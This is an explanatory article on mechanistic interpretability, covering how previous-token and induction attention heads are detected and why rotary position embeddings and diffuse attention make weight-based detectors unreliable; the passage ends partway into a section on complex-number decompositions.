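# Why attention circuits are hard to find in models with rotary position embeddings and diffuse attention

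## What are previous-token and induction heads, and how are they usually found?

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process every token position in parallel and use units called attention heads to move information from earlier positions to later ones. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations inside such a network produce its outputs.

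If a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, a model will usually raise its probability for "Lovelace". In a well-known result, researchers traced this behavior in small models to two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described this pair in 2021 and devised most of the tests that others still use to find it. Their models represented position differently from many later ones, which use rotary position embeddings (a scheme that rotates parts of each query and key by an angle that grows with position). The tests also assume that a head concentrates its attention on one token, which not every head does.

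### How an attention head works

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. It then keeps one running vector per position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head typically works in 64 or 128, so heads can write to separate directions of the stream without interfering with one another. What a head writes stays available to later layers unless something removes it.

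A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. The head then does the following:

1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at the current position and every earlier one.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head's dimension $d$. This gives a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$.
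3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}$.
4. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position, averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight $A_{ij}$. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a moderate lead in score becomes a large lead in weight. For example, if one of five positions scores 5 and the others score 0, that position receives about 97% of the attention.

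The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Substituting the queries and keys into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

so a single matrix, $W_{QK}$, settles where the head attends. This is the QK (query-key) circuit. In the same way $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ settles what the head copies from a position once it attends there, and this is the OV (output-value) circuit. The two are separable. One can run the model, record the attention pattern, hold it fixed in a second run and study the OV circuit alone, which is then a plain linear map. Much of the appeal of the approach by Elhage and colleagues lies in this step, since it replaces a complicated nonlinear object with two matrices that one can multiply, compare and take eigenvalues of.

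### The two-head circuit

When a model reaches the second A in the sequence A B C D A, a good guess for the next token is B.

One head acting on raw embeddings can't make that guess by induction. Its score for position $j$ depends only on what the stream holds at $i$ and at $j$, and the embedding of B carries no trace of the A before it. Something has to put that trace there first, which is the job of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At each position it attends one step back, and its OV circuit writes the identity of the preceding token into a separate set of directions in the stream. Afterwards the stream looks like this:

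| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the current A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | no |
| 4 | D | "preceded by C" | no |
| 5 | A (current) | "preceded by D" | no |

The induction head is in a later layer, and its query at position 5 comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from the "preceded by" directions instead of the tokens themselves, so the query best matches position 2, which holds B, rather than position 1, which holds A. The head attends to position 2, where its OV circuit reads B and raises the logit for B. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, in which a later head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote.

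The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested it on random token sequences, each repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The induction heads in their two-layer model still attended to the right places.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) added further evidence by comparing models with and without the ingredients of the circuit. One-layer models never developed induction heads, and their predictions improved much less with longer context than those of deeper models. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include the key from the preceding position, which made a previous-token head unnecessary, one-layer models improved too. The researchers also used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a model to see how its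 behaviour changes. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all the benefit from context. They did not ablate their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they rated their evidence there as mainly correlational.

Even in toy models, the standard description fits the previous-token head far better than the induction head. In a replication printed with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced a head's attention scores in two-layer attention-only models with an idealised version. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss in performance caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches of the A B ... A kind) recovered about 65%, and letting the rule also match on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

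### The usual detectors

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads largely from the weights. This is much harder in large models, which interleave attention with MLP layers (these transform each position separately and nonlinearly). Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated, and it raises that token's logit. Testing for this behavior requires only the model's activations.

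**The previous-token score** is the average attention from each token to the one before it. If the offset is the query position minus the key position, this is the mean attention at offset 1:

$$\text{PT}(h) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A^h_{i,\,i-1}.$$

Olsson and colleagues computed the previous-token score on ordinary text from the training distribution and averaged it over ten examples. A head that always puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1.

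**The induction score**, or prefix-matching score, uses the random-token test. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. Let $P$ be the length of the sequence. The token at position $i$ also occurred at $i-P$, $i-2P$ and so on, and an induction head should attend to the positions just after those copies. With $Q$ for the set of positions after the first repeat,

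$$\text{Ind}(h) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\;\sum_{m \ge 1,\; mP < i} A^h_{i,\; i-mP+1}.$$

With $P = 25$ the target in the most recent repeat lies at offset 24.

The original paper's appendix mistakenly describes the target as the token that "preceded" the earlier copy. It should be the token that followed it, consistent with the paper's own explanation that the head attends to whatever induction would predict next. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) describes the target correctly and uses 50 random tokens instead of 25.

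A smaller ambiguity concerns the averaging. Both papers describe the score as an average of attention values, but a literal average over every earlier copy cannot exceed 0.5 with four repeats, because later tokens must split a total attention of 1 among two or three targets. Yet Olsson and colleagues report a head scoring 0.94, and Crosbie and Shutova report heads scoring up to 0.98. These scores are possible if the score sums over the copies, as the formula above does, or counts only one of them, so scores from different codebases may not be on the same scale.

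On natural text, a head might attend to the right place for the wrong reason, for instance because "Lovelace" is a plausible word after "Ada" anyway. Testing on random tokens rules out that explanation. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the same reason for using them, and scores each head by how closely its attention pattern matches that of an ideal induction head.

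Olsson and colleagues paired the induction score with a copying score, which measures how far a head's output raises the logit of the attended token compared with other tokens. Later studies often omit the copying score. Crosbie and Shutova and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) rely on prefix matching alone. Both cite Bansal and colleagues (2023), who pruned heads in ascending order of copying score and found that the model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed. Copying is therefore too common among heads to single any out. Without the copying score, however, the test covers only half of the original definition. Crosbie and Shutova call their heads "behavioural" induction heads and say that a true one needs mechanistic verification.

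**The K-composition score** works on the weights and measures the link between two heads. Suppose an earlier head $h_1$ has copied information from position $j-1$ to position $j$. The stream at $j$ then contains the term $W_{OV}^{h_1} x_{j-1}$, and when a later head $h_2$ computes its score, that term contributes $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} x_{j-1}$ (up to scaling). The product of the two matrices in the middle is the connection. Elhage and colleagues measure its size relative to the sizes of its parts:

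$$\text{K-comp}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is zero if nothing $h_1$ writes affects $h_2$'s keys, and it grows as the directions $h_1$ writes line up with those $h_2$ reads. Two randomly oriented matrices would still give about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, in a stream of 768 dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the value they expect from random matrices of the same shape.

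The first published diagram of these scores was wrong because a bug in the team's linear-algebra library had changed the order of the matrices in the product. That reordering can change the Frobenius norm, though not the trace or eigenvalues. The corrected diagram still shows the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore had more composition than the original text described.

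A high K-composition score shows that one head reads another's output, but not how it uses that output. To find out, Elhage and colleagues extended the same product to the token embeddings and examined its eigenvalues. Mostly positive eigenvalues indicate that the later head attends preferentially to positions whose preceding token is the same as the current token, which is what induction requires. Olsson and colleagues summarised this as a single number, the trace of the product, weighting each earlier head by how strongly it attends to the previous token. In their small models, this number correlated well with the induction score. That correlation is the main reason to believe that the quick behavioural test picks out heads with the right mechanism, but it comes only from small models.

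Attention entropy, $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$, measures how spread out a head's attention is from a given position. It is 0 when one token gets all the attention and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention whatever its content. Elhage and colleagues had already seen similar behavior in 2021, when their induction heads attended to the start token whenever there was no match. Because the value vector at such a token is small, they weighted their attention diagrams by the size of the value vector at each position.

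### How the early models represented position

A dot product of two embeddings doesn't depend on where the tokens stand, so a transformer needs some extra device to make "the previous token" mean anything to a head. Elhage and colleagues added a position vector $p_i$, made of sine and cosine waves, to the stream's content immediately before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Olsson and colleagues used the same kind of scheme, which resembles one that Press and colleagues proposed in 2020. The score becomes

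$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + p_j)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Position enters as part of the input, and $W_{QK}$ stays the same at every position. This makes a previous-token head easy to build. Shifting a set of sine waves by one position is a fixed rotation, so $W_{QK}$ can contain that rotation, which makes the term $p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$ peak when $j = i-1$. The values never receive position vectors, so the scheme adds no positional information to the residual stream.

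How a model encodes position affects which circuits it can form. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, adds position vectors to the residual stream, and in 2022 Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that it has a second route to induction besides the two-head circuit described above. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and retrieves that copy's *position*. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. This route works through the later head's queries, so a search for K-composition with a previous-token head would miss it.

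Elhage and colleagues mention rotary embeddings, which already existed when they wrote, only in passing. They note that explicitly encoding relative position makes it straightforward to attend to a fixed offset, and an appendix on model details refers to "distorted QK matrices like rotary". They avoided the distortion by using a different scheme.

### What the detectors assume

The weight-based tests assume that each head has one fixed QK matrix. The K-composition score and the eigenvalue test both multiply $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ by other weight matrices and treat the result as a property of the head. That was sound for the models of 2021 and 2022. In a rotary model, a rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$ changes with the offset between tokens, so there is no single matrix to multiply. The previous-token and induction scores don't have this problem because they are calculated from the attention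 pattern after the model has computed it.

Both scores assume that a head has a sharp attention pattern. They average the attention weight on one designated target, or a handful of them, so they favour a head that puts most of its attention there over one that spreads it widely. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores among the heads they studied, with a sharper distribution in small models than in full-size ones, so any cutoff is a judgement call. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B, or some thirty heads, scored 0.3 or higher. One cannot tell from the score whether the rest contribute nothing to induction or each contribute a little.

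Finally, labelling heads by score assumes **one behaviour per head**, meaning that a head that passes the test does little besides induction, and that the heads that pass are the ones performing induction. This was the weakest of the three assumptions from the start. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and that also aligned words across English, French and German. The head mentioned earlier that scored 0.94 also attended to earlier lines built on the same abstract template, placing about 65% of its attention correctly.

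The random-token test also favours token-level copying over copying by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or phrases by meaning and work alongside token-level heads. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A string of random tokens has no meaning to paraphrase, so the test is poorly suited to finding concept-level heads.

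## How does a rotary model attend to the previous token?

A rotary model encodes position by rotating each head's queries and keys just before taking their dot product, rather than by adding position vectors to the residual stream. A head attends to the previous token if its queries and keys line up best when they are one step apart. Jianlin Su described the scheme in 2021, and EleutherAI brought it to a wider audience the same year in *Rotary Embeddings: A Relative Revolution*. Many open models now use it, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

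### The rotary score

Two coordinates of a query can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and so can the same two coordinates of a key. The dot product of the two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The head turns the query's arrow by $i\theta$ and the key's arrow by $j\theta$, where $i$ and $j$ are the positions of the query and the key, and $\theta$ is a fixed angle per token, the rotary frequency. The lengths stay the same, and the angle between the arrows changes by $(i-j)\theta$. Position therefore affects the dot product only through the offset $\Delta = i-j$. If both tokens moved 100 positions further along, both arrows would turn by an extra $100\theta$ and the dot product wouldn't change.

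A head with $d$ dimensions has $d/2$ such pairs, each with its own frequency. Let $R_i$ be the matrix that performs all the turns for position $i$. It has one block per pair along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos i\theta_m & -\sin i\theta_m\\ \sin i\theta_m & \cos i\theta_m\end{pmatrix}.$$

Transposing a rotation reverses it, and turning forward by $j$ steps and back by $i$ is the same as turning by $j-i$ steps. Therefore

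$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_i^\top R_j\, k_j = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j.$$

Writing $R(\Delta)$ for $R_{-\Delta}$ and substituting $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and $k_j = W_K x_j$ gives the full score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

The head therefore has a different QK matrix for every offset, whereas each head in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied had only one. Over a context of 8,192 tokens, the head has 8,192 matrices, all computed from the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The static QK matrix, which omits the rotation, is the matrix for offset 0, where a token attends to itself.

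Multiplying out the score pair by pair separates content from position:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{m=1}^{d/2} \lVert q_i^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert k_j^{(m)}\rVert \cos(\theta_m \Delta + \varphi_m).$$

Here $q_i^{(m)}$ and $k_j^{(m)}$ are the two arrows in pair $m$, and $\varphi_m$ is the query's angle minus the key's angle before any rotation. The tokens' content determines the arrows' lengths and $\varphi_m$, while position affects the score only through $\theta_m\Delta$. EleutherAI's derivation goes in the opposite direction, from the requirement that the score depend only on the query, the key and the offset to the conclusion that the angle must grow by the same amount with each position.

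### Frequencies, the base and partial rotation

The frequencies form a falling sequence,

$$\theta_m = b^{-2(m-1)/d}, \qquad m = 1,\dots,d/2,$$

where $b$ is called the base. Whatever the base, the first pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a full turn roughly every 6.3 tokens. The last pair turns by only about $1/b$ radians per token. Su's default base was 10,000, and Llama 3 uses 500,000. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, point out that with the old base even the slowest pair would turn about twice over Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens. A query and key that matched at short range could then point in opposite directions at long range. Raising the base slows the slow pairs a great deal but barely changes the fastest ones, which matter most for a previous-token head.

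Barbero and colleagues show that for any query and any offset, one can choose a key whose score peaks at exactly that offset. Rotary embeddings therefore don't have to make attention fade with distance, contrary to a common belief. If queries and keys are random Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every offset. The fading appears when queries and keys already point the same way before rotation, the case Su and colleagues analysed.

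Some models rotate only part of each head. According to *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), EleutherAI's Pythia models rotate 25% of the dimensions. A head in Pythia-410m has 64 dimensions, so 16 of them, or eight pairs, take part. Llama 3 rotates all 128. With partial rotation the dot product splits into two sums, as Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, writes it:

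$$\sqrt d\; s_{ij} = \sum_{\text{rotated pairs}} \big(q_i^{(m)}\big)^{\!\top} R^{(m)}(\Delta)\, k_j^{(m)} \;+ \sum_{\text{unrotated}} q_{i,n}\,k_{j,n}.$$

The second sum is the same at every offset, so that part of the head does have one fixed matrix.

Google's Gemma 4 uses both full and partial rotation. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), its sliding-window layers rotate every pair with a base of 10,000, while its full-attention layers rotate only the first quarter of the pairs, with a base of one million. Barbero and colleagues had tried a milder version of partial rotation when they trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on held-out Wikipedia text was 4.441 with the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated, 4.463 with full rotation, and 4.859 with no rotation. The first two scores are very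 close, so the result mainly suggests that models can do without rotation in the slow pairs, at least at the 8,192-token length tested.

### Tuning a head to offset 1

Suppose a head has a single pair with frequency 1, and every query and key arrow has length 1. Before rotation, each key arrow points 1 radian ahead of each query arrow, so $\varphi = -1$. Each step of offset moves the query 1 radian forward relative to the key. The two line up at offset 1, and the score at offset $\Delta$ is $\cos(\Delta-1)$, ignoring the division by $\sqrt d$. A second pair with frequency 0.3, tuned to offset 1 in the same way, adds $\cos(0.3(\Delta-1))$ to the score.

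| Offset | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 4 | −0.99 | 0.62 | −0.37 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.23 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.82 |

On its own, the fast pair has a false peak at offset 7, because the extra 6 radians are nearly a full turn. The slower pair has turned only about a quarter of the way round by then, and it pulls the total down to 0.73. The slower pair does little to separate offset 1 from its neighbours, though, since the fast pair supplies 0.46 of the 0.50 lead over offsets 0 and 2. With both pairs, there is still a false peak of 1.82 at offset 20, and removing it would take a third, even slower pair. After the softmax, a lead of 0.50 would also give only a mild preference for the previous token unless the arrows were much longer.

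Jonasson studied Phi-1, a small Microsoft model that rotates 32 of each head's 64 dimensions. For each of the model's 768 heads, he averaged the queries and the keys, then measured the angle between the two averages in each rotated pair of dimensions. In the fastest pair, the heads with the longest average vectors clustered around an angle of 1 radian, so that pair's contribution to the attention score peaks at offset 1, the previous token. In one head that attends to the nearest few tokens, the largest contribution came from a pair so slow that it completes less than half a turn over the model's 2,048-token context.

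When Jonasson left the slow pair out of the calculation, the scores for the nearest 50 or so tokens all rose by about the same amount, which makes no difference after the softmax. But at some longer distances the remaining pairs came back into phase, and the head would have attended to tokens there. The slow pair keeps the scores at those distances low. His method uses averages, so it misses tokens whose keys differ sharply from the rest, such as attention sinks.

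The worked example also assumes that every token produces the same query and the same key. Token content varies, so that sameness has to come from somewhere. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, builds a previous-token head by hand from a residual stream in which one coordinate always equals 1. His $W_K$ reads only that coordinate and turns it into the key $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ at every position. His $W_Q$ is the same matrix turned back by one step and multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. Every pair then reaches its maximum at offset 1, where the score before scaling is $\alpha d/2$, and at any other offset it is

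$$\alpha \sum_{m=1}^{d/2}\cos\big((\Delta-1)\,\theta_m\big) \;<\; \frac{\alpha d}{2}.$$

The larger $\alpha$ is, the more sharply the head attends to the previous token. Wendler tried values of 1, 10 and 100 on a 20-token sequence and noted that real previous-token heads usually look like the $\alpha = 100$ version.

### How models with absolute positions do it

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) points out that one can read GPT-2's position vectors directly from a weight matrix. A rotary model such as Pythia has no such matrix.

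GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors, one per position, which trace out a helix. The model's main previous-token heads don't seem to use the sine-wave scheme that Elhage and colleagues used, in which a head attends to the previous token by matching each position vector with its neighbour. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share one vector, leaves these heads' attention patterns almost unchanged.

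The position signal they do use comes from earlier heads, which attend about equally to all the tokens before them and so leave a trace of each token's position. A head in the third layer then scores later positions higher, but lowers the score of any token that resembles the current one, including the current token itself. The causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the previous token scores highest. This head and its closest counterpart in the next layer put only about twice as much attention on the previous token as on everything else combined.

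In the fifth layer, another head combines the output of several such heads and attends far more sharply, putting about a hundred times as much attention on the previous token as on the rest. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts this head's attention pattern. The mechanism also works less well on repeated words, because reducing attention to the current token also reduces attention to an identical neighbour. Most of the evidence for this account is attention plots on single prompts, so some details may not generalize.

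Barbero and colleagues prove that a single head with no positional information can't be a previous-token head. If the input is a start token followed by the same token twice, the two copies have identical keys, so they get equal attention and neither can get more than half. Several heads working together can overcome this limit, as they do in GPT-2. A rotary head can attend to the previous token on its own, in the first layer.

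The difference also appears in a statistic of query-key structure that *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* uses to rank the heads in seven models. The top five previous-token heads in each model had a median rank in the top fifth for rotary models and in the bottom quarter for models with learned absolute positions or ALiBi (which lowers scores in proportion to distance). Three of the models, one of them rotary, have 64-dimensional heads, so head size doesn't explain the difference. In the rotary models, the scores of these previous-token heads peak at offset 1 and then oscillate with distance, as the cosines in the worked example do.

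Rotary models still end up with some positional information in the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* recovers it from Pythia by feeding in sequences of random tokens and averaging the residual stream at each position. A later head could therefore use this information as well as the rotation.

### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues wanted to find out which frequencies a trained model relies on. They ran Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations and measured the average length of the query and key arrows in each pair. The product of the two lengths is the most that a pair can add to the score. Each head has 128 pairs, and the slow pairs had the longest arrows in every layer. The researchers think the slow pairs carry meaning, because their result barely changes with the distance between two tokens. The fast pairs had long arrows mainly in the first and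 last layers.

In the first layer, two of the sixteen heads used the fast pairs heavily. Head 5 attends from each token to itself, and head 8 attends to the previous token. The researchers found that heavy use of the fast pairs was a consistent sign of a positional head. They repeated part of the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, where the slow pairs again had the longest arrows and a self-attending head in the last layer used the fast ones. That analysis didn't include a previous-token head.

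Their proof that a rotary head can attend sharply to the previous token uses the same design as the worked example. Let every query be some vector $\psi$ and every key be $\psi$ turned forward by one step. With a single frequency $\theta$, and again ignoring the division by $\sqrt d$, the previous token receives the weight

$$A_{i,i-1} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{\Delta\neq 1}\exp\!\big(\lVert\psi\rVert^2\,[\cos((\Delta-1)\theta)-1]\big)}.$$

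At frequency 1, every cosine in the sum is below 1, because no nonzero whole number of radians is a multiple of a full turn. Every exponent is therefore negative, so as $\psi$ gets longer, the sum shrinks towards zero and the weight on the previous token approaches 1. For any fixed maximum sequence length, the head can put arbitrarily close to all its attention on the previous token.

If the head has only one frequency, the guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. Offset 45 is 44 radians past the peak, which is very nearly seven full turns, so its score is less than 0.02% below the peak. To give the previous token 100 times the weight of the token at offset 45, $\lVert\psi\rVert^2$ would have to be about 29,000. Using many frequencies avoids the problem, because they rarely all line up again at the same offset. In one of Gemma's self-attending heads, no single pair had an arrow longer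 than about 10, yet the pattern was sharp.

Gemma follows this design only approximately. If it followed it exactly, the score on the target would equal the product of the query's and key's lengths, the largest value possible. On a short sample, head 5 reached roughly 70–80% of that maximum on its own token, while the previous-token head reached only 18–45% on its target. Barbero and colleagues expected the previous-token head to fall further short, because it has to learn a one-step rotation instead of just making queries and keys equal. The head doesn't need perfect alignment, though. On all seven tokens they list after the start token, the previous token's score was more than 10 higher than the current token's, which becomes a ratio of tens of thousands to one after the softmax.

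A third head in Gemma combines position with content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The fast pairs pick out the previous position. One very slow pair adds about 25 to the dot product when the key belongs to the start token and subtracts about 85 when it doesn't, which makes the start token the default.

Arrow lengths show which frequencies could matter to a head, but not how the head behaves without them. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) controls which frequencies the heads can use in a deliberately simple model. Changing the available frequencies changed the model's accuracy on tasks that depend only on position or only on token identity, and heads with access to low frequencies could do well on the identity tasks.

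### Why the pattern barely depends on the tokens

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads that favour one offset, which appears as a diagonal line, or slash, in the attention pattern. A previous-token head favours offset 1. They averaged each head's attention at a given offset over 500 prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and counted the head if the average was at least 0.1. That threshold is low for a previous-token head, but far above the roughly 0.001 that evenly spread attention would give at offset 1. Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all had such heads at offsets below 5.

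When random tokens replaced the prompts, most of the heads kept more than half of their original score, and scores were generally similar or higher. The pattern therefore can't come from the meaning of the prompts.

The explanation lies in the queries and keys before rotation. For each head, Cheng and colleagues stacked the queries of all tokens into a matrix and calculated how much of its total squared size lay along a single direction, and they did the same for the keys. In each model, the average for the slash heads was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and it was lower for other heads. The lengths also hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean. If every token has nearly the same query and nearly the same key, the lengths and starting angles in the rotary score become constants:

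$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{m=1}^{d/2} A_m\cos(\theta_m\Delta+\varphi_m).$$

The score can then vary only with the offset. This argument is strongest when both queries and keys are nearly constant. If only one of them is, the score can still depend partly on token content through the other.

Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 pairs into fast, medium and slow groups, then removed rotation from six pairs at a time, all in the same group. Removing it from fast pairs lowered the slash scores most, followed by medium pairs and then slow pairs. This agrees with what Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma. It is also consistent with Jonasson's slow pair, since a pair that barely turns can still lower the scores of distant tokens in one head without affecting the average much.

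The same mechanism can produce a peak much further back. Using a much lower threshold of 0.001, the researchers found heads in Qwen that favour offsets of 804, 937 and 1,934, again with nearly constant queries or keys. At those distances, evenly spread attention would give each token less than half the threshold.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce a previous-token head under these conditions. Their model is a two-layer transformer that learns a simple regression task from examples in its input. Gradient descent first concentrates the first layer's attention on the previous token, then trains the second layer to find the example that matches the question, much as an induction head would. They assume that all tokens share a constant component, that the first layer's queries and keys depend only on that component, and that the cosines of the relevant frequencies add up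 to a sharp spike. They also hold the key weights fixed. The proof therefore shows that these conditions are sufficient in a small model, but not that large models learn their previous-token heads in the same order.

In real models, the constant component seems to serve the same purpose as the coordinate that Wendler set to 1. Cheng and colleagues traced it in the first layer, where the input is just the token embeddings. In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings all lie at a similar angle to one shared direction, and the slash heads' weights pick out that direction. The researchers attribute the effect in Qwen to large constant vectors that the model adds to its queries and keys.

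Wendler suggested searching for purely positional heads by looking for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matrices of rank one, which respond to a single direction. That search would probably miss the slash heads. Cheng and colleagues found that these heads' weight matrices have a much higher effective rank than the queries and keys they produce, so the near-constancy of those queries and keys is visible only when real token vectors pass through the weights.

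## Why do a rotary head's weights hide what it does, and what reveals it?

The static QK matrix gives a rotary head's score only at offset 0, but whether the head attends to the previous token depends on its score at offset 1. Two heads can have the same static matrix but very different scores at offset 1.

### Two heads with the same static matrix

Two example heads each have a single coordinate pair with a frequency of 1 radian per token. As in the previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues constructed, all tokens share the same key and the same query. The query arrow starts 1 radian behind the key arrow in the backward head and 1 radian ahead of it in the forward head. If all the arrows have length 1, the score is $\cos(\Delta-1)$ for the backward head and $\cos(\Delta+1)$ for the forward head, again ignoring the division by $\sqrt d$.

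| Offset | Backward head | Forward head |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the next token) | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 (the previous token) | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.54 | −0.99 |

The backward head is a previous-token head. The forward head would attend most to the next token if the causal mask didn't block it, and it gives the previous token a low score.

Suppose both heads read their queries and keys from one direction $c$ of the residual stream, along which every token has the value 1. Both static matrices then equal $\cos(1)\,cc^\top$, so they have the same eigenvalues and norm. Multiplying them by an earlier head's output weights also gives the same K-composition score for both heads.

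Flipping the sign of the second coordinate in every query and key turns the backward head into the forward head. Without rotation, that flip would change nothing, because the two minus signs cancel in the dot product. The same is true of any invertible change of basis, as long as the queries and keys change in compensating ways. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, works out which of these changes are still harmless in a rotary model. Within each pair of coordinates, one may turn the queries and keys by the same angle, or stretch one and shrink the other to match. For a head with 128 dimensions, a general change of basis has 16,384 adjustable numbers, but a harmless one has only 128. The static matrix is the same under all of these changes, so it can't separate heads that differ by a change that matters in a rotary model.

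Researchers who know about this problem often use the static matrix anyway, because it is the obvious way to put rotary and non-rotary heads on one scale. O'Desky (2026) acknowledges the problem in *On attention heads and bilinear forms* but uses the offset-0 matrix for the 1,328 rotary heads in a survey of 9,512 heads from fourteen models. At that offset, rotary heads look much like ALiBi heads, which handle position outside the QK matrix. O'Desky counted heads whose symmetric part has positive and negative eigenvalues of nearly equal overall size. These made up 50% and 54% of heads in the two rotary models and 50% and 55% in the two ALiBi models, compared with 6–34% in models with learned absolute positions.

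Two other papers deal with the rotation explicitly. *BELT* (2026), which compresses the keys and values that a model stores during generation, includes the relative rotations in its objective. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) moves the rotation from the matrix to the tokens by multiplying each token's vector by a matrix that depends on the token's position. The static matrix then gives the correct score. This works well for studying a particular prompt, where every token has a known position, but it doesn't help with a search through the weights alone, where there are no token positions.

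### Splitting the score into real and imaginary parts

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, a preprint by Li Hengyu of the University of Tokyo, recovers the missing information by treating each coordinate pair as one complex number. An arrow with coordinates $(u,v)$ becomes $u+\mathrm{i}v$, where $\mathrm{i}$ is the square root of −1, and turning the arrow by an angle $\alpha$ multiplies this number by $e^{\mathrm{i}\alpha}$.

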